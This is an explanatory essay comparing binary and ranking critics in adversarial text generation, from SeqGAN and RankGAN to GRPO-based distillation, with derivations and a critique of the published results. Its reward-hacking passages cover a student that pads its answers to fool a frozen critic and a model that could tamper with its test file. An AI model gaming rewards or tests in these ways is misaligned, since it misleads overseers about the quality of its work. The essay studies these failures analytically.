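# Ranking critics and binary classifiers in adversarial text generation: does comparison stop a generator from gaming its critic?

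## How a critic trains a text generator

Adversarial text generation trains one model, the generator, to write by having a second model, the critic, judge its text. The critic learns to tell the generator's text from reference text, which is the human, expert or teacher writing that the developers want the generator to resemble. The critic's judgment serves as the generator's reward, and training adjusts the generator to increase that reward. Researchers also call the critic a discriminator, a ranker or a reward model, and the generator a policy or a student.

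In most early systems, the critic was a binary classifier that took one text at a time and estimated the probability that it was real. In *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2017) replaced the classifier with a critic that ranks texts against each other, arguing that a yes-or-no verdict is too restrictive for something as varied as language. Several language-model systems since 2025 also train their critics on comparisons. Whether such a critic is harder to exploit is a separate question from whether it improves the generator's writing.

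### The adversarial game

Both models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. The direction of each step comes from the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter.

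Training a generator against a critic in this adversarial way goes back to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), which compared the generator to counterfeiters and the critic to the police. Training alternates between the two models. The training program draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones, and updates the critic to label them more accurately. It then keeps the critic fixed and updates the generator so that the critic rates its output as more likely to be real. In the 2014 experiments, each model got one update per turn.

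Goodfellow and colleagues also worked out where this process should end. For any given generator, the best possible critic assigns a text x the probability

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) is how likely x is under the reference source and q(x) is how likely it is under the generator. A sentence three times as common in the reference text as in the generator's output gets 3/4. If the generator comes to match the reference source exactly, every text is equally common in both and the critic's output is 1/2 everywhere. That is the equilibrium. The critic can do no better than a coin toss, and the generator has nothing to gain by changing.

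The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a critic that reaches its optimum before each generator update. Real training meets neither condition, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee does not extend to practical networks. A perfect critic gives a high score only to text that the reference source produces more often than the generator does, so a trick that no human writer uses would score close to zero. A generator can therefore gain from tricks only to the extent that the critic is imperfect.

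### Why text needs reinforcement learning

The 2014 design suited images because an image is a grid of numbers, and a small change to a number gives a slightly different image. The gradient can therefore pass from the critic's output back through the pixels to the generator's parameters.

This chain breaks when the output is text. A text generator computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities. The critic's gradient can only guide small changes to the output, and there is no word one percent of the way from "good" to "fine". *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016) describes one solution, which replaces the random draw with a continuous approximation that has a gradient. The other is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and training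 makes the well-rewarded ones more likely.

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) took the second route and is the standard historical example of a binary critic used as a reward. It treats writing as a series of decisions, each choosing the next word given the words so far. When a text is finished, the critic estimates the probability that it is real, and that probability becomes the reward. The update, known as a policy gradient, raises the log-probability of each chosen word in proportion to the reward. The gradient runs through the generator's own probabilities, which are continuous, and the reward enters only as a multiplier. The critic can therefore be anything that returns a number, which is why later researchers could replace it with a ranker without changing the rest of the system.

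The generator receives its reward only when the text is finished, but it has to learn which words along the way were good choices. Yu and colleagues dealt with this by simulation. At each point in an unfinished text, the generator completes the text several times, the critic scores each completion, and the average score serves as an estimate of the value of the words so far.

They first trained the generator in the ordinary way, to predict the next word of real text, and then began the alternating updates. In a synthetic test, they used a randomly initialised network as the "human" author so they could compute the exact probability of each generated sequence under the true source. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, fell from 9.038 with ordinary training to 8.736. They also asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry to judge whether each of 60 short poems was written by a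 human or a machine. The experts attributed 54% of the adversarially trained generator's poems to a human, compared with 42% of the poems from ordinary training and only 60% of the real ones. I think this result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only twenty poems from each source and each poem was just twenty characters long.

The stability of training depended on how often Yu and colleagues updated the generator relative to the critic. When they updated the generator many times for each critic update, the generator improved quickly at first, but the critic fell behind and gave what they called a "misleading signal".

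### Two losses for the critic

A critic of the kind used here ends in a single number, its score for a text. The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns any score s into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero giving exactly one half. Write h for the score of a human text and g for the score of a generated one. The binary loss is

−log σ(h) − log(1 − σ(g)).

It is low when the human text scores well above zero and the generated text well below. The Bradley–Terry loss, named after the two authors of a 1952 model of paired comparisons, is

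−log σ(h − g).

The ranking loss sets the probability that the human text wins the comparison to the logistic function of h − g, where h is the critic's score for the human text and g is its score for the generated text. The loss is low whenever h is well above g, whatever their absolute values. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains its critic this way, on pairs of answers from a strong teacher model and a weaker student.

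Suppose the critic gives the human text 2.0 and the generated text 0.5.

| | Binary loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | human text real: 0.88; generated text real: 0.62 | human text beats generated text: 0.82 |
| Loss | 0.13 + 0.97 = 1.10 | 0.20 |
| Loss if both scores rise by 3 | 3.54 | 0.20 |
| Upward push on the human score | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Downward push on the generated score | 0.62 | 0.18 |

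The critic scores the real text above the generated text, so the Bradley–Terry loss is already small. The binary loss is more than five times as large, nearly all of it because the generated text's score is on the "real" side of zero. The pushes in the last two rows are the gradients. The binary loss mostly lowers the generated text's score, while the Bradley–Terry loss raises the real score and lowers the generated one by equal amounts.

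A Bradley–Terry critic's scores have no fixed zero. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the loss depends only on score differences, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt does not change it. A score of 0.5 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

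Binary critics are still in use. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one with the binary loss to tell human-written work from a language model's. They multiplied the critic's probability by the result of a correctness check to get the generator's reward.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

Most of these recent systems turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and the critic scores each one. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far a single update can go and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

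If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.3, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the advantages are −1.23, −0.49, +0.25 and +1.48. Adding ten to every reward would leave the advantages unchanged. A Bradley–Terry critic's scores have no fixed zero, but this does no harm under GRPO because only the order and relative spacing of the scores within the group affect the generator.

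Now suppose all four answers get 0.7. Every advantage is zero because no score differs from the average, so the generator learns nothing from that prompt, however good or bad the answers were. *DAPO* (2025) documents this on tasks with right and wrong answers. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct answers, and a smaller share of each batch provides any training signal. *DAPO* discards prompts whose answers all get the same score and samples others until the batch is full. The same arithmetic favours graded scores over bare labels for an adversarial critic, because a critic that could only return "real" or "fake" would give the generator no guidance whenever all four answers got the same label.

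Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of magnifying small differences. Rewards of 0.702, 0.705, 0.708 and 0.713 produce practically the same advantages as the four in the example, although their spread is a hundred times smaller. Near equilibrium, a good critic's scores should be almost equal, but the trivial differences that remain can affect the generator about as strongly as real differences did earlier.

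### Gaming and mode collapse

Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without making the text better or closer to the reference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. In one example, Chi and colleagues trained a student model against a critic that they had stopped updating. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the typical answers of the teacher it was supposed to imitate. The critic presumably still gave those answers high scores.

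Measuring reward hacking properly requires a second reward that the generator cannot influence. Damani and colleagues used one in an arithmetic task where the model could tamper with the file that tested its solution. They defined the rate of hacking as the reward under the tampered test minus the reward under the original. Free text seldom has such a reward, so researchers have to look for symptoms such as runaway length or use other judges.

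Mode collapse is a loss of variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as a model concentrating on a small set of high-reward responses while suppressing equally valid alternatives. *MaskGAN* (2018) gives the example of a text generator that was trained with bad settings and produced the line "It is a very funny film that is very funny".

The two failures overlap, but either can occur without the other. A generator that pads every answer may still vary its topics and wording, and one that repeats a single excellent sentence has collapsed even though each copy would pass for human work. Training the critic further does not necessarily fix collapse. The critic can learn to recognize an overused phrase, but the generator may then switch to another stock phrase. *MaskGAN* reports this kind of movement between common patterns.

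### Three choices behind a critic

The term "ranking critic" doesn't specify how developers train the critic, what input it receives for each judgment, or whether they keep training it while the generator trains. Whether a generator can game the critic depends on all three.

A critic can be trained on comparisons and still be separable, meaning that it scores each text alone and any comparison is made afterwards by subtracting one score from another. The critic of Chi and colleagues is trained on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, but it is separable because it takes a prompt and one answer and returns one score. During the generator's update, the critic's input does not include the teacher's answer. If extra length raises the score of a single answer, nothing in the comparison loss prevents the generator from raising its score by writing longer answers.

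A joint critic reads both texts together before it gives a verdict. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) built one from a language model that reads an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The generator gets a full reward when the critic picks its answer by mistake and can get a partial reward for a tie. They argue that when the generator is as good as the expert, a binary critic can only guess, so its rewards become noise, whereas a critic that sees both answers can declare a tie. Seeing both also lets the joint critic check the generator's answer against the expert's. That could make some tricks easier to catch, though it does not rule out tricks that exploit the comparison itself.

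The remaining choice is whether to freeze the critic or co-train it, so that it keeps learning from the generator's newest outputs. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may become inadequate as the generator changes, and its iterative version of GRPO retrains the reward model on fresh samples mixed with 10% older data. The student whose answers grew to 1,300 tokens was trained against a frozen critic. When Chi and colleagues updated the critic alongside the student, they saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps. Both critics were separable and used the Bradley–Terry loss, so comparison cannot account for the difference.

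| System | How the critic learns | What it reads for a verdict | Does it keep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | real/generated labels | one text | yes |
| Damani and colleagues | human/generated labels | one text, or features drawn from it | yes |
| Chi and colleagues, main system | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | one answer | yes |
| Chi and colleagues, frozen variant | Bradley–Terry loss on pairs | one answer | no |
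| Cai and colleagues | reward for picking out the expert, with ties | two answers together | yes |

Comparisons between systems are hard to interpret when the systems differ in more than one way. Cai and colleagues, for instance, report unstable training with a binary version of their critic, but that version differs from the joint critic in both its training task and the text it reads. The instability is evidence against that particular binary critic, but it doesn't show whether the missing comparison or the missing second text was responsible.

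## How RankGAN ranks text against human references

RankGAN, by Lin and colleagues, keeps most of SeqGAN, the binary-critic system of Yu and colleagues. It uses SeqGAN's policy gradient, a recurrent network to generate text and a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of words, to evaluate it. The main change is to the critic, which Lin and colleagues call the ranker. The ranker measures how closely a sentence resembles a piece of human writing, then compares that score with the scores of other sentences, whereas SeqGAN's critic estimates the probability that a sentence is human.

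RankGAN's scoring method comes from web search. Huang, He and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Deep Structured Semantic Models for Web Search using Clickthrough Data*, trained a network to rank web pages for a query. The network turned the query and each page into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and scored each page by how closely its vector's direction matched the query's. Training raised the score of the page a user had clicked relative to four randomly chosen pages the user had not clicked. RankGAN, which Xiaodong He also worked on, uses nearly the same formulas, but replaces the query with a human-written reference sentence and the pages with the sentences to be ranked.

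The analogy with search is loose in one respect, because a query and the page someone clicked usually share a topic, whereas RankGAN draws its references at random from the human text. A caption about an aeroplane may serve as the reference for a caption about a bathroom. The ranker can reliably learn little from such a pairing except that people wrote both.

### From a sentence to a ranking score

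The ranker's network first converts a sentence s into a feature vector y_s. The same network converts the reference sentence u into y_u. The ranker then computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

α(s|u) = (y_s · y_u) / (‖y_s‖ ‖y_u‖).

This is the cosine of the angle between y_s and y_u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Only direction matters because the formula divides by the lengths ‖y_s‖ and ‖y_u‖, so the ranker cannot raise a score without limit by making the numbers in a vector larger.

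Next, the ranker compares the sentence with a comparison set C. For a human sentence, C contains generated sentences, and for a generated sentence it contains human ones. A formula known as the softmax turns the similarities into shares of a total:

P(s|u, C) = exp(γ α(s|u)) / Σ exp(γ α(s′|u)),

where the sum runs over s itself and every sentence in C. The shares are all positive and add up to one. The constant γ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects them.

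Suppose a human sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the reference and a generated sentence has 0.4. With γ = 1, the human sentence's share is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.4) = 0.55, close to an even split. With γ = 10, the share rises to e^6 / (e^6 + e^4) = 0.88. Lin and colleagues chose γ by experiment and do not report its value.

A single reference could be a poor match for a perfectly good sentence, so the last step averages the share over a set U of references:

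R(s|U, C) = the average of P(s|u, C) over the references u in U.

If a second reference gives cosines of 0.50 for the human sentence and 0.45 for the generated one, the human share for that reference at γ = 10 is 0.62. The ranking score is the average of 0.88 and 0.62, which is 0.75.

RankGAN's ranker is a separable critic because it scores each sentence on its own, by cosine similarity to the reference, then compares the scores in the softmax.

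### The reward for the generator

The generator's reward for a finished sentence is that sentence's ranking score among human sentences. If a generated sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.4 and three human sentences have similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the generated sentence's score is 0.21 at γ = 1 and 0.03 at γ = 10. If all four similarities were equal, its score would be 0.25.

Unfinished sentences have no ranking score, so Lin and colleagues estimated their value with rollouts, the same simulated completions that SeqGAN uses. The ranker scores each completion against the references and the comparison set. It keeps training on the generator's new output, so it is a co-trained critic. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) note in their survey, *Neural Text Generation*, that RankGAN needs more computation to train than its rivals because it samples extra human text.

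The human sentences in the comparison set influence the generator less than one might expect. For a given reference and comparison set, generated sentences with a higher cosine similarity to the reference always get a higher reward. Stronger human competitors lower these rewards but do not change their order. In effect, the generator learns to write sentences whose vectors point in the same direction as those of human sentences.

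### The ranker's objective for a single pair

Lin and colleagues began with an objective of the same form as the original adversarial game, with the ranking score in place of the critic's probability. The ranker maximizes, and the generator minimizes,

average of log R(h|U, C⁻) + average of log(1 − R(g|U, C⁺)),

where h is a human sentence, g is a generated one, C⁻ is a set of generated sentences and C⁺ is a set of human ones. They found that the ranker learned better in practice with a different second term, and the objective that they actually used to train it was

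average of log R(h|U, C⁻) − average of log R(g|U, C⁺).

The change looks minor, since both versions raise the ranking scores of human sentences and lower those of generated ones. Lin and colleagues do not work out what it does to a single pair, but this takes only a few lines of algebra. Take one human sentence, one generated sentence and one reference, and let

d = γ (α(h|u) − α(g|u)).

The human sentence's share is exp(γα(h|u)) divided by the sum of the two exponentials. Dividing top and bottom by exp(γα(h|u)) turns this into 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which is σ(d), the logistic function of d. The generated sentence has the remaining share, σ(−d). The original objective therefore becomes

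log σ(d) + log(1 − σ(−d)) = 2 log σ(d).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by −2, where each sentence's score is γ times its cosine. The sign is negative because the ranker maximizes this expression.

The objective in actual use becomes

log σ(d) − log σ(−d) = log(σ(d)/σ(−d)) = log e^d = d.

The logistic function drops out, and for a single pair the ranker maximizes γ times the human sentence's cosine similarity minus γ times the generated sentence's.

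| d | Human sentence's share | Upward push on d, original objective | Upward push on d, objective in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 1 |

The pushes are the slopes of the two objectives. Under the Bradley–Terry form, the ranker learns most from pairs it has in the wrong order and almost nothing from pairs it already separates well. The form in use makes it learn equally from all pairs, and the push on the human sentence's cosine doesn't depend on the generated sentence. Both sentences still affect the ranker's parameters, but they do so through separate terms, as in a binary loss, so nothing in the objective depends on how the two compare.

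Each cosine lies between −1 and 1, so d cannot exceed 2γ. Without this bound, the ranker could increase d forever, and this objective would have no maximum.

With larger comparison sets, some interaction returns. Suppose there are K human sentences with the same cosine and K generated sentences with the same lower cosine. Each sentence competes with the K sentences of the other kind, and the objective in use becomes

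log((1 + K e^d) / (1 + K e^(−d))).

For K = 1, this equals d. For larger K, its slope is between 1 and 2. The gradient therefore does not vanish on pairs that the ranker has already separated, whereas under a Bradley–Terry loss it falls towards zero.

Two later reimplementations removed even this remnant. One is a modified copy of the SeqGAN code on GitHub, and the other is Hu's (2020) *Source code for textbox.module.Discriminator.RankGANDiscriminator*, written for a text-generation library. Both programs put all the human and generated sentences in a batch through a single softmax, so every share has the same denominator. When the program subtracts the average log-share of the generated sentences from that of the human ones, the denominator cancels, whatever the batch size, leaving only the difference between two average similarities. The original code may have behaved differently, since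 Lin and colleagues define separate comparison sets for human and generated sentences. But anyone who tested "RankGAN" with either program tested a critic whose training loss did not compare individual sentences.

In the published reviews of the paper by Lin and colleagues, one conference reviewer objected that the original GAN proof of equilibrium needs a critic that outputs a proper probability of "real" versus "fake", and that the ranking score does not guarantee this. For instance, a ranker that cannot distinguish one generated sentence from three human ones gives it a score of 1/4, where a binary critic would give 1/2. The reviewer thought the objective looked more like that of an energy-based GAN, in which the critic assigns low "energy" to real data and high energy to generated data. Lin and colleagues say that their game does have an equilibrium when the generator matches the human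 text, but that it is an open problem how such a system would converge to that equilibrium.

### The results

Lin and colleagues compared RankGAN with SeqGAN and with a generator trained only to predict the next word, using synthetic sequences and three kinds of real text.

| Test | Ordinary training | SeqGAN | RankGAN | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sequences, oracle NLL (lower is better) | 9.038 | 8.736 | 8.247 | – |
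| Chinese poems, BLEU-2 | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.812 | – |
| Image captions, BLEU-2 / 3 / 4 | 0.781 / 0.624 / 0.589 | 0.815 / 0.636 / 0.587 | 0.845 / 0.668 / 0.614 | – |
| *Romeo and Juliet*, BLEU-2 / 3 / 4 | 0.796 / 0.695 / 0.635 | 0.887 / 0.842 / 0.815 | 0.914 / 0.878 / 0.856 | – |
| Chinese poems, human rating out of 10 | – | 3.58 | 4.52 | 6.69 |
| Image captions, human rating out of 10 | – | 3.44 | 4.61 | 6.42 |

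RankGAN outperformed SeqGAN on every measure. How strongly this result supports ranking depends on the measures and on how Lin and colleagues ran the comparisons.

The synthetic test follows the set-up of Yu and colleagues, in which 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens came from a randomly initialised network, the oracle. At each step, Lin and colleagues drew one training sequence, one generated sequence and one reference, which is the single-pair case above. Oracle NLL is the average negative log-likelihood of the generator's sequences under the oracle. Random tokens scored 10.310 in Yu and colleagues' tests. The other methods levelled off after about 200 epochs (passes through the training data), while RankGAN kept improving and ended at 8.247.

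Lin and colleagues give one figure per method, with no spread across repeated runs. Their baseline figures match those published by Yu and colleagues to the third decimal, so they probably reused them instead of retraining the baselines. Random variation between runs may account for part of the gap between RankGAN and the baselines. *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* (2023) reports scores of 8.42 ± 0.31 for RankGAN and 8.63 ± 0.19 for SeqGAN on the same test.

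For the real text, the main measure was BLEU, which counts how many of the short word sequences in a generated text also occur in human text. BLEU-2 covers single words and pairs, BLEU-3 adds sequences of three words, and BLEU-4 adds sequences of four. The poems were 13,123 Chinese quatrains of 20 characters each. The captions came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the generator trained on 80,000 of them without seeing the pictures. *Romeo and Juliet* supplied only 2,500 training sentences and 565 test sentences.

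The poem result shows why a higher BLEU score need not mean better writing. RankGAN's poems scored 0.812 on BLEU-2, above the 0.746 that Yu and colleagues reported for real poems, yet raters placed them more than two points below human ones. A generator can exceed the human BLEU score by using common word pairs more consistently than poets do. The BLEU comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues used a larger selection of 16,394 quatrains. That difference also weakens the comparison with SeqGAN, if its 0.738 is the older published figure.

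The human ratings are the best evidence in the paper. Lin and colleagues asked 57 native Mandarin speakers to grade poems from 1 to 10, and 28 native or proficient English speakers to grade captions on the same scale. The raters saw a random sample of 15 texts from the different sources. Human poems scored only 6.69 and human captions 6.42, so those scores are a more useful benchmark than 10. RankGAN closed about 30% of the gap between SeqGAN's scores and the human scores for poems, and about 39% for captions.

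Those are sizeable improvements, and they are not an artifact of a metric based on word counts. But Lin and colleagues report no spread for the ratings and did not include the ordinarily trained generator, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether RankGAN's adversarial stage improved on ordinary training. The general standard was also low, judging by the sample captions in the paper. One of RankGAN's is "This bathroom has brown bench", and one of SeqGAN's is "A tennis player who is in the ocean".

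The caption ratings don't support the further conclusion Lin and colleagues draw from them, that their objective can increase the diversity of the wording. People who grade a small sample of sentences for quality cannot tell whether the generator would keep writing much the same sentences, and the paper doesn't measure diversity. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a benchmark for text generators, found that RankGAN scored about the same as SeqGAN on BLEU-2 for held-out captions but produced less varied output.

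### Why repetition improves oracle NLL

Oracle NLL has a more basic flaw than the lack of repeated runs. It measures how likely the generated sequences are under the oracle, but not whether they cover the range of sequences the oracle produces.

Suppose an oracle writes sentence A half of the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A generator that has learned these proportions perfectly gets an oracle NLL of

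−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03.

A generator that always writes A, which has probability 0.5 under the oracle, scores −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Lower is better, so this generator beats a perfect copy of the oracle even though it never writes the other two sentences. A generator always gets the best possible score by repeating the oracle's most likely sentence.

Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, showed that a generator with ordinary training can reach a lower oracle NLL than RankGAN just by lowering its temperature, which makes likely words even more likely to be drawn. The generator's oracle NLL was 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1, 5.50 at 0.4, and 4.58 close to zero, where it writes the same sequence over and over. RankGAN's was 8.25, and reaching it took a second network and a stage of adversarial training.

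The oracle's own text, which the generator is supposed to imitate, has a worse oracle NLL than one sequence repeated forever. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, report a value of 5.750 for the oracle's text at a length of 20 tokens.

RankGAN's score is well above 5.750, so the generator had not collapsed to a single highly likely sequence, but some of its lead over SeqGAN could still come from a narrower range of output. The reverse measurement, how likely the oracle's text is under the generator, would help to settle this. In the three-sentence example, the generator that only writes A gives B and C a probability of zero, so its reverse score is infinitely bad. Lin and colleagues did not report a reverse score, but *Improved Training of Mixture-of-Experts Language GANs* reported 7.14 for RankGAN, 6.61 for SeqGAN and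 5.96 for ordinary training, where lower is again better. The sum of the two measures was practically identical for all three, at 15.0, so on these figures a loss in coverage offset RankGAN's gain in the likelihood of its sequences.

BLEU, as used here, has the same weakness. Caccia and colleagues point out that a generator could get a perfect score by repeating one good sentence. Only the human ratings independently support the claim that individual sentences improved, and they don't measure how varied the generator's output is either.

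### What could account for the improvement

Lin and colleagues argue that ranking should help because a relative judgment suits language better than an absolute label, a critic can assess quality better by "viewing a set of data samples collectively", and ranking scores relieve the vanishing gradient problem. The first argument is part of the general question of whether a ranking critic can in principle learn more than a classifier, but the experiments are relevant to the other two.

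The reported results count against the collective-viewing argument. Lin and colleagues report that results were not sensitive to the size of the comparison set or the reference set, and that learning curves for different sizes converged to similar results. If seeing many sentences together improved the ranker's judgment, larger sets should have produced a better generator. Their clearest measured lead, on synthetic data, came from a comparison set of one sentence. They give no figures for the other sizes, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of the large benefit the argument suggests.

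Vanishing rewards are a more plausible explanation. Lu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two critics that rank five sentences in the same order. One gives the three worst sentences scores of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. SeqGAN multiplies each update by the reward, so the first critic gives the generator almost nothing to learn from. A very accurate binary critic can therefore train a generator less effectively than a mediocre one.

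RankGAN's rewards cannot become that small if γ is low. With γ = 1 and one human sentence for comparison, a generated sentence's share is between 0.12 and 0.88, because the two cosines differ by at most 2. Even at 0.12, raising the sentence's cosine by 0.1 raises the reward by about 0.01, which is enough to guide the generator. With γ = 10, the lowest possible share is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the problem can return. The protection therefore comes from the bounded cosine and a moderate γ, and a binary critic with a bounded score would have the same protection.

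Guo and colleagues found another way to get it. Their system, LeakGAN, has a binary critic, but it converts the critic's scores into rewards according to their rank among the generated sentences in the batch:

reward = σ(12 × (0.5 − rank / batch size)).

For a batch of three with critic scores of 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²⁰, the rewards would be 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. These rewards give the generator a strong signal about which of its sentences is best, even though the critic was trained only on labels, not comparisons. Guo and colleagues credit RankGAN with the idea, but they apply ranking to the reward and don't change how the critic is trained.

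RankGAN differs from SeqGAN in the loss, the form of the score, the use of references and the scale of the reward, and the published results measure only the combined effect of these changes. Finding out which ones matter would require ablations, tests that remove or replace one component at a time. One could train a critic with the binary loss on the same bounded cosine score. Another could keep the comparison but replace the cosine with an unbounded score, using the Bradley–Terry form so that the objective still has a limit. A third could keep SeqGAN's critic and only rescale its rewards. Lin and colleagues ran none of these ablations. The reviewer who raised the objection about equilibrium ended by writing that it was "not clear why this method should lead to such improvement".

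Lin and colleagues did not test whether the generator gamed the ranker either. They could have done so in the synthetic experiment, where the oracle scores text independently of the ranker. Plotting the ranker's reward against oracle NLL would have shown whether the reward kept rising after the NLL stopped improving, but they plotted only the NLL. It fell steadily, so the generator probably wasn't fooling the ranker with sequences that the oracle would almost never write. The generator may still have retreated to a few safe sequences, since that would also have lowered the NLL.

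## Whether a ranking critic can learn more than a classifier

Lin and colleagues justified RankGAN partly by claiming that a binary critic limits an adversarial system's learning capacity, but they did not define capacity. The term could mean the range of judgments a critic's network can represent, how well the critic learns from limited data, or how much its rewards help the generator.

A separable ranking critic can represent no more than a binary critic, because both are networks that turn one text into one score. Developers can train the same network with either loss, and the choice does not change which functions it can compute. A joint critic can represent more because it reads two texts together. For example, it could rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which no set of separate scores can reproduce. This added capacity is useful only if the best possible judgments require it.

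### The ideal scores

Ma and colleagues proved that the ideal score under the Bradley–Terry loss is the log-density ratio plus a constant for each prompt. The log-density ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the reference source to its probability under the generator.

For the proof, fix a prompt with a finite number of possible answers. The reference source gives answer A with probability p(A), and the generator gives it with probability q(A). Both probabilities are positive for every answer. Training draws one answer from each source. Let A and B be any two different answers.

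1. A comes from the reference source and B from the generator with probability p(A)q(B). The reverse happens with probability p(B)q(A).
2. When this pair comes up, A is therefore the reference answer in a fraction p(A)q(B) / (p(A)q(B) + p(B)q(A)) of cases.
3. The critic's estimate of that fraction is σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the score. The average loss on the pair is lowest when the estimate equals the true fraction.
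4. Since σ(d) = a/(a + b) exactly when d = log(a/b), the best difference in scores is log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B)).
5. If every answer's score is log(p/q) + c, every pair has its best difference at once. The total loss is a sum over pairs, so no other scores can do better. The constant c cancels in every difference, so the loss leaves it free, and it can vary from prompt to prompt.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the ideal binary critic as D = p/(p + q). Its logit, the score before the logistic function, is log(D/(1 − D)) = log(p/q), which is the same ratio without the free constant.

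Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of answer. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the opposite.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Student's probability | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Ideal binary logit | 1.39 | −1.39 | 2.77 |
| One ideal set of Bradley–Terry scores | 5.00 | 2.23 | 2.77 |

Pairs with A from the teacher and B from the student make up 64% of all pairs, and the reverse pairs make up 4%. The odds are therefore 16 to 1, so the gap is log 16.

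GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant difference between the two ideal critics' rewards. Each answer therefore gets the same advantage from both critics, so the generator learns the same thing from either.

This equivalence holds only if the reward is the binary critic's logit. SeqGAN and the system of Damani and colleagues use its probability instead, which preserves the order of the answers but not their spacing. Three answers with logits of −6, −3 and 0 have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 if the logits are the rewards. Their probabilities are 0.002, 0.047 and 0.5, which give advantages of −0.80, −0.60 and 1.41, so the generator gets much less guidance about which of the two weaker answers is better. A comparison between a Bradley–Terry critic and a binary critic can therefore show a difference caused by the scale of the reward. Using the logit as the reward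 would remove that difference without changing the critic's training.

The theorem assumes that the critic has unlimited data, that its scores are unrestricted, and that every answer has a positive probability under both sources. If the generator produces an answer that the reference source never would, the ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so both losses push the score for that answer down without limit.

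An ideal critic of either kind also goes out of date as the generator changes. In the example, a generator trained against the frozen scores could keep raising its reward until it always answered A, although the teacher answers A only 80% of the time. A retrained critic would then score B above A. Comparison does not prevent this form of mode collapse, because the gap between the frozen scores for A and B is the same under both losses.

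RankGAN's own ranker is less informative at its optimum. For a single pair, its training objective reduces to the difference between two bounded scores. If the network could assign any score within the bounds, it would do best to give the maximum to every text with p greater than q and the minimum to every text with p less than q. The ideal ranker would therefore output, in effect, a binary label, scoring a text slightly more common in human writing than in the generator's output as high as one a thousand times more common.

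### What reading both texts adds

A similar calculation shows what a joint critic could gain. Suppose it sees texts a and b in random order, one from each source. Either the reference source wrote a and the generator wrote b, or the reverse. If the sources wrote independently, the probability that a is the reference text is

p(a)q(b) / (p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)) = σ(log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))).

The right-hand side uses only one number for each text, and neither number depends on the other text. An ideal separable critic provides both numbers, so even a joint critic of unlimited ability cannot improve on it. The ideal verdicts also never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

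Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2008) proved a related result in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*. When each item is either positive or negative, no rule that examines two items together can put fewer pairs in the wrong order than a rule that scores each item by its own probability of being positive.

The formula depends on the two texts being independent given the prompt, which is normally the case when the generator does not see the expert's answer. If the critic could not see the prompt, it could use each text to infer what the other should contain, so reading both could help even an ideal critic.

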